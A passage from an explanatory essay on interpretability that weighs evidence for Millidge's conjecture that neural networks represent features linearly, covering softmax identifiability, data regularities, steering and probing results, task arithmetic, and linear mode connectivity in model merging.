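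Individual features also transferred unevenly. After conversion, probes fitted to the smaller Pythia model worked about as well on the larger one as probes fitted to the larger model itself. Vectors that make a model answer in another language transferred well from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one for some languages and poorly for others. Converted sparse autoencoders were clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model, but they were a good starting point for further training. In the Pythia models, starting from them took 30% to 50% less computation to reach high accuracy than training from scratch.

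These experiments mostly connect middle layers, which the identifiability theorem doesn't cover, and they compare models trained on the same data. They show that the models arrange much of their information in similar ways, but not that the arrangement is additive, because a linear map can also map one model's circle of weekdays to another's.

### Regularities in the data

If predictions largely determine the geometry of the last layer, the reason why that geometry is linear should lie in what the model has to predict. Marconato and colleagues make this connection exact for pairs of tokens. The differences u(easy) − u(easiest) and u(lucky) − u(luckiest) are parallel, in the part of the space that affects the output, if and only if

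log [P(easy) / P(easiest)] = β log [P(lucky) / P(luckiest)]

in every context, with the same number β. The question about vectors becomes a question about English: do the contexts that favour "easiest" over "easy" also favour "luckiest" over "lucky", and to a proportional degree? Meaning plays no part in the proof, which would work equally well for four meaningless strings with the same pattern of probabilities.

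The same reasoning can also predict curves. If the similarity between the contexts of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, arranging the months in a circle rather than a straight line preserves this pattern.

How often a subject and its answer occur together in the training data also seems to matter. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and others studied GPT-J and OLMo in 2025 and found that a single matrix can convert a subject into its answer for relations whose pairs often occur together, such as countries and their capitals. They found no such matrix for companies and their chief executives, which occur together less often. This difference gives a testable prediction about which relations will look linear in a new model. But Lee and colleagues consider it open whether frequency causes the linearity. A model may also represent frequent pairs most prominently,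 and a matrix can extract a prominent answer more easily.

Another explanation is that networks must handle new combinations of features. Five features with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations, too many to learn separately. An additive code needs only 46 vectors: one for a reference combination and nine displacements for each feature. In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge similarly writes that linear representations are good for generalisation and compression, especially when the data are too varied for a network to memorise.

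Under strict conditions, generalisation requires an additive code. Suppose a network has to name an object's colour and shape from linear readouts of z. Its colour scores must depend only on the colour, so that a blue circle and a blue square get the same ones, and its shape scores must depend only on the shape. If the readout vectors span the space, the scores determine z through a linear map, so z must be the sum of a part that depends only on the colour and a part that depends only on the shape.

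The code need not be additive if these conditions fail. If the right answer only has to score highest, z can deviate from the sum, as in the earlier example of four points in a plane. If some directions affect no readout, z can take any value along them. And a nonlinear decoder can read codes that aren't additive, such as the onion-like code of the small recurrent networks. So although an additive code makes generalisation easy, a network can generalise well without one.

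Lee and colleagues cite a test in which addition worked better for embeddings of new combinations of attributes, such as age, gender and occupation, than it did after the researchers shuffled the attributes at random. This is evidence that such codes exist in practice, though beating shuffled data is a weak test.

### Does gradient descent prefer simple representations?

Millidge's own explanations are mostly conjectures about training. One is that neural networks, or the gradient descent that trains them, favour simple solutions, and linear ones are simple. Another is that gradient descent has trouble learning strongly nonlinear functions, while common activation functions such as the ReLU are already almost linear. (He also appeals to the theory of very wide networks, which concerns the weights more than the features.)

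Several results from earlier sections count against these explanations, at least in their simple form. Whipp found large differences in linearity between corresponding blocks of GPT-2 and Pythia, even though both models use the same activation function. Janiak and colleagues found that models with random weights responded almost linearly to a change in activations, and that training made the response less linear. If gradient descent has a general bias toward linear functions, the task's requirements can override it.

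Later in 2023, Millidge proposed that we see linear representations because gradient descent can't find any others. The idea is that gradient descent is a weak method that makes progress only where the loss is smooth and shaped roughly like a bowl. A large network has an enormous number of combinations of weights, and the loss happens to have this shape for a few of them. Training improves those few, while the others contribute random noise that averages out. The proposal would explain why large networks train better than small ones and why developers can often delete many weights afterwards. Millidge called it highly speculative and conceded that other theories explain the same facts. If it is right, the combinations that matter should stay about the same throughout training, so researchers could test it by trying to identify them early and remove the rest.

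The weak point is the step from an easy training problem to a linear representation. Fitting a and b in the earlier function a sin x + b cos y is easy because the squared error is a convex quadratic in a and b, but the function is still nonlinear in x and y. Gradient descent also found the onion-like code and the circle of weekdays, so it can't be limited to single directions. Millidge himself suggests that representations may have a linear part, a nonlinear part and some noise, and that researchers mistake the nonlinear part for noise.

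### Interference and independent evidence

One of Millidge's readers argued that superposition itself favours linear codes, because they are less sensitive to the false signals between overlapping features. Suppose that the false signal is e and that a feature's strength rises from 0 to 1. A linear readout rises by exactly 1, whatever e is. A readout that squares its input rises by

(1 + e)² − e² = 1 + 2e,

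which is 1.6 if e is 0.3 and 0.4 if e is −0.3. The effect of the feature now depends on which other features happen to be present. The reader suspected that someone could prove linear codes to be the most robust, but didn't know of a proof.

The example supports the claim for squaring, but not for all nonlinear readouts. A threshold at 0.5 filters out false signals of 0.3, and results on how many features fit in a space show that nonlinear readouts can handle far more features at once than linear ones. Interference is therefore a better argument for storing features as sums than for reading them linearly. Millidge replied that a network that memorises its data can also use nonlinear codes to reduce interference, because it can fit their boundaries to individual examples, but that a network that has to generalise can't do this.

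Another reader tried to explain why the world might suit linear codes. In physics, the energy of a large system is close to the sum of the energies of its parts, because distant parts hardly interact. If the parts of a scene or a text are likewise independent once we know some general facts about it, the log-probability of the whole is the sum of the log-probabilities of the parts.

Suppose that snow on a roof multiplies the odds that a photograph shows winter by 4, and that a person in a heavy coat multiplies them by 3. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 12, which adds 1.39 + 1.10 = 2.49 to the log-odds. A network with a softmax output can compute this by adding one vector for the roof and another for the coat. If the clues aren't independent, addition counts some of the evidence twice. The reader admitted that the approximation is very loose and that the mathematics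 isn't ready, but this is the most promising of the conjectures, because it identifies a property of the data that would make addition the correct calculation.

### Why in the middle layers?

The proofs about softmax all concern the last layer, but Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. In the studies they survey, probing and steering for sentiment and political perspective work best in the middle layers and then get worse. In a model with 28 layers, probes and steering vectors for traits such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at layer 15. Studies also found nonlinear representations most often in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

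Part of the discrepancy may come from comparing different features. The theorems concern features that distinguish one next token from another. A text's sentiment influences many later words but may matter little for the next one, so training puts less pressure on the last layer to keep it readable. This could explain why the structure fades towards the last layer, but not why it arises in the middle layers.

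Transformers also use softmax internally, to turn attention scores into weights. If the other positions stay the same, adding a vector to the activation that forms the query shifts the log-ratio of any two attention weights by a fixed amount, apart from rescaling. Training might therefore push middle layers towards linear codes in a similar way. But the proofs don't carry over, because text determines which next tokens are probable, not where a model should attend.

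Image models suggest that a linear latent space doesn't require a softmax over labels or words. Variational autoencoders learn to reproduce pixels, yet adding a smile vector works in their latent spaces. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) looked for linear features in a model that recognises individual gorillas in photographs. The model is DINOv3, a general vision model, trained further with a triplet loss, which compares three pictures at a time and moves two pictures of the same animal closer together than pictures of different animals. This further training used no labels for sex or age and no layer that assigns pictures to classes.

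Linear probes could still detect both features in gorillas that neither the model nor the probes had seen in training. Given one picture of a male and one of a female, the best probe for sex ranked them correctly 91% of the time, and the best probe for age did about as well (89%). Blackbacks, maturing males that can be hard to tell from adult females, mostly fell between the adult females and the fully mature males, as we would expect if the direction tracks degrees of a feature.

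Nolting and colleagues also added the sex direction to the activations and checked which other gorilla the model ranked as most similar. In 24% of cases, the top match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, compared with less than 4% for random directions. Steering for age worked less well, with a substantial effect only at strengths that also pushed many activations outside their normal range.

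This is good evidence that the model uses a linear feature nobody trained it to have, but weak evidence about the triplet loss, because sex was already about as easy to read from DINOv3 before the extra training. The extra training mainly changed the directions, and in the last layer the probes for sex before and after it had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. To find out whether a triplet loss can create linear features or only preserve them, researchers would have to train a network with it from random weights.

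## Does the success of adding and averaging weights support the view?

Much of Millidge's evidence is that adding and averaging the weights of whole networks often works. It isn't obvious how this relates to whether a direction in latent space represents a feature such as sunglasses.

### Adding and subtracting skills

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a narrower task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the resulting change in the weights a task vector. If θ₀ lists all the original weights and θ₁ lists them after fine-tuning on task 1, then

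τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀.

Task arithmetic builds a new network with the weights

θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …),

where the researcher picks the number λ using held-out data. Averaging k networks fine-tuned from the same original is the special case λ = 1/k. A low-rank adapter is a compact task vector, in which the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. When they added two task vectors, the resulting network kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the networks fine-tuned on each task. When they added all eight, the best network kept 91.2%. Subtracting a task vector from a large CLIP model lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, but lowered accuracy on a general test of image recognition only from 75.5% to 72.9%. They also fine-tuned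 GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Random vectors of the same size had little effect.

Even analogies worked to some extent. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp reviews, Ilharco and colleagues combined

τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text),

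giving the sentiment vector a coefficient of its own. The smallest model reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% after fine-tuning on Amazon sentiment alone and 91.1% after fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. In the largest model, the analogy gained only 0.1 points.

### Two different sums

Millidge's conjecture is about one network's activations for different inputs, as when we measure the displacement for sunglasses on some faces and add it to the activation for another face. Merging combines different networks, and at best the merged network's activation for a picture x is the average of h_A(x) and h_B(x), the activations of networks A and B for that picture. This doesn't tell us what happens if we add network A's activations for two different pictures.

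The two kinds of sum would coincide if fine-tuning acted like a steering vector. In a single layer, the connection is easy to see. Changing the weight matrix from W to W + ΔW changes the layer's output for an activation z by ΔW z. For the simplest adapter, ΔW = uwᵀ, this change is (w · z)u. The adapter reads z with the probe w and adds the vector u in proportion to the reading. Two adapters on the same matrix add exactly:

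(W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)z = Wz + ΔW₁z + ΔW₂z.

But this equation holds for all matrices, so it isn't evidence about any particular network. Support for the view depends on whether the change is roughly the same vector for every input and whether later layers handle the sum correctly.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) use this connection to turn adapters into steering vectors. They calculate how fast an activation changes as an adapter's strength rises from zero, then average the result over many inputs to get one vector per behaviour. The approximation has two errors, one from curvature (the activation may not change in proportion to the strength) and one from averaging over inputs that respond differently. They prove that certain second derivatives of the activation bound both errors.

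Kunda and colleagues report that these vectors control single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods. This is good evidence that some weight changes act much like directions in the latent space. But their vectors became more accurate when they used a merging method designed to keep the second derivatives small, so weight changes in ordinary merges match these directions less closely.

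### Are networks linear in their weights?

One theory would make task arithmetic work automatically. For small changes τ in the weights, the output F for an input x is approximately

F(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ F(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇F(x; θ₀),

where ∇F lists how fast the output changes with each weight. If this stays accurate throughout training, the network is in the neural tangent kernel regime. The kernel is a measure of similarity between two inputs, the dot product of their gradients ∇F, and it determines what such a network learns. In this regime, the effect of τ₁ + τ₂ is the sum of the separate effects.

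Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that the approximation becomes exact as a network's layers become infinitely wide. A toy example illustrates why. Suppose the output for some input is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₀₀₀₀b₁₀₀₀₀) / 100,

and every weight starts at 1 or −1. If training moves each weight by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, the terms linear in these changes add up to 2. The products of two changes add up to at most 0.01. Many tiny changes therefore have a large combined effect that is almost perfectly linear.

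The paper found good agreement with the theory in some networks of practical size, but linearity in the weights doesn't support Millidge's conjecture. The theory implies that hidden activations barely change during training, so a very wide network would keep almost the same representations it had when its weights were random. Othello-GPT's representations clearly did change, since linear probes read the board much better from the trained network than from an untrained one. Because the theory describes networks that don't learn new features, it can't explain why learned features have directions.

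Fine-tuning could still be nearly linear, because it changes a trained network only slightly. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this on the same eight image tasks. The researchers added ordinary task vectors to the linear approximation of CLIP instead of CLIP itself. If fine-tuning were linear, this would make no difference. The table shows the average accuracy after adding all eight vectors.

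| | Small CLIP | Large CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary task vectors in the real network | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linear approximation | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Task vectors trained in the linear approximation | 76.5% | 88.5% |

The linear approximation reproduces only 38% of the improvement in the small model and 52% in the large one, so the rest depends on nonlinear effects. The last row shows that networks forced to be linear are easier to merge, but they can be less accurate on their individual tasks. In *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026), they lost several points of accuracy.

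### Tasks that leave each other alone

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that task arithmetic instead requires weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the output only for inputs from its own task. For two tasks, this means

F(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = F(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) if x belongs to task 1,

and the same with the numbers exchanged if x belongs to task 2. The effect of τ₁ can be as nonlinear as we like, provided that τ₂ doesn't interfere with it.

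This is different from additivity in a latent space. The vector for traffic signs must not change the network's output on satellite pictures, and the definition assumes that no picture belongs to both tasks. Millidge's conjecture is about features that occur together in one picture, such as a face with both sunglasses and long hair. A network could meet the definition by processing traffic signs and satellite pictures with separate neurons, without combining two features.

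CLIP was close to disentangled for small coefficients, but the error grew when both coefficients exceeded 1. Disentanglement also depended on pretraining, the general training that precedes fine-tuning. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a small network for each task from the same random weights, the networks averaged 48.5% accuracy. Adding all their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

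### Straight lines between networks

We can also look at what happens between two trained networks. They have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low for every mixture of their weights,

αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α from 0 to 1.

The usual measure is the loss barrier, the highest loss along this line minus the average loss at its two ends.

Averaging can fail even if both networks compute the same function. The earlier network for detecting exactly one of two features computed ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A). If a second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, averaging the weights gives ReLU(0) + ReLU(0), which is zero for every input. Independently trained networks probably arrange their neurons differently, so averaging their weights often gives a network with a high loss. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear mode connectivity typically requires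 that the two networks share the early part of training or that one network's neurons be reordered to match the other's.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, examined the activations of image classifiers that they had connected in either of these ways. In nearly all layers, they found

h(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ∝ αh(θ_A) + (1 − α)h(θ_B),

where h(θ) is the activation of the network with weights θ and ∝ means that the two sides have the same direction. They call this property layerwise linear feature connectivity. Independently trained networks whose neurons they hadn't reordered matched much less well.

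The algebra of one layer shows what the property requires. If W_A and W_B are the two networks' weight matrices and h_A and h_B are the activations entering the layer, then

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(h_A + h_B) = ½(W_A h_A + W_B h_B) − ¼(W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B).

The averaged layer gives the average output only if the last term is zero. Zhou and colleagues found that it was very small, even though both the weights and the activations differed between the networks. The ReLU must also preserve the average. For readings of 4 and 2, averaging before or after the ReLU gives 3, but for 4 and −2, averaging before gives 1 and averaging after gives 2. For the most part, then, the same neurons need to be active in both networks. This is strong evidence that connected networks are compatible, but not that features add within either of them.

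### From one task to several

In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), Zhou, Chen and colleagues from the same research group extended this result to networks fine-tuned on different tasks. They found that the two sides were approximately equal in length as well as direction, which they called cross-task linearity. They observed it in image models and in the language model T5. It became stronger with longer pretraining and when the fine-tuning tasks resembled the pretraining task.

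They also prove that, apart from smaller terms, the deviation from exact linearity is at most

½ α(1 − α) c ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²,

where c measures curvature and ‖θ_A − θ_B‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Halving the distance reduces this limit to a quarter. Any smooth function is almost linear over a short enough distance, so cross-task linearity can arise simply because fine-tuning from a shared starting point doesn't move the weights far.

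The high cosine similarities are also weaker evidence than they seem that merged activations are close to the average. Suppose fine-tuning changes the activation (10, 0) to (10, 1) in one network and (10, −1) in another, and the merged network has (10, 0.5) instead of the average (10, 0). The cosine similarity between the merged activation and the average is 0.999, but the error is half as large as the change from fine-tuning. *SyMerge* (2024) also found high cosine similarities for seven pairs of image tasks, but its measure has the same weakness.

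One experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes much closer to Millidge's conjecture. They ran a picture through two fine-tuned networks, averaged their activations in a middle layer, and passed the average to the remaining layers of the original network. With the averaged activations, the original network could do both tasks, while activations from either fine-tuned network alone were useful only for that network's task. Subtracting the change that fine-tuning had made to an activation made the original network worse at the fine-tuned task but not at its general one.

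These results show that a real decoder can use sums of activations. But Zhou and colleagues computed a new displacement for every picture by running the fine-tuned networks on it. A feature direction has to work for pictures that played no part in finding it, and this experiment doesn't test that.

### Larger models and bigger merges

Zhou and colleagues left large language models for later work. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for mathematics, programming and translation. They added increasing fractions of each task vector and checked whether the output changed in proportion. It didn't for whole models, but it came very close for single layers, and for the attention and feed-forward parts within them, when these received the same input throughout. Small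 departures from linearity apparently build up over many layers, as they do when researchers approximate each layer by a matrix. Dai and colleagues got better merges by choosing separate coefficients for each part.

Longer fine-tuning makes merging harder. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the loss barrier between specialised language models grew with training time, but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overtrained models. The paper calls this barrier moderate and attributes its size to the low-rank adapters, which limit how far the weights can move. If the loss is the usual average per token, though, a barrier of 0.35 makes perplexity up to 1.4 times as high.

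Adding more models can also cause interference. If one specialist raises a weight by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the average loses both changes. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures interference by the variance of such changes and estimates that the damage grows with the square root of that variance. Yet *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that task arithmetic improved steadily as more models were merged. With four or more, it reliably beat the best single model in three of four model families. The two findings are compatible because the second study measured average performance across benchmarks, which a merge can raise while losing some of each specialist's skill. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), merged models keep their skills most consistently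 when the models are similar in size and the tasks are related.

Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. One might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. Lubana and others, cited in the 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, found that networks with dissimilar mechanisms can't be linearly connected. This fits the finding, raised by one of Millidge's readers, that language models can settle into disconnected solutions.

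### How much this evidence should count

Neither kind of linearity implies the other. For example, a face generator may have perfect directions for sunglasses and long hair. If we copy it and reorder the copy's neurons, along with their weights, the copy produces the same faces and its directions still work, but averaging its weights with the original's may produce nonsense. Conversely, task vectors add perfectly in an infinitely wide network, even if its nearly random activations have no direction for sunglasses.

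Successful merging should therefore raise our confidence in Millidge's conjecture only slightly. We would expect most of this success from small changes to a shared starting point, whether or not the network's features have directions. Experiments that link weight changes to activations are stronger evidence, but they are few and mostly concern whole tasks or behaviours.

A better test would be to fine-tune one copy of a face generator to add sunglasses and another to add long hair. If Millidge's conjecture explains merging, each fine-tuning should move the latent vectors of all faces by about the same amount in the same direction. Adding both displacements to the latent vectors in the original generator should then produce the same faces as merging the weights.
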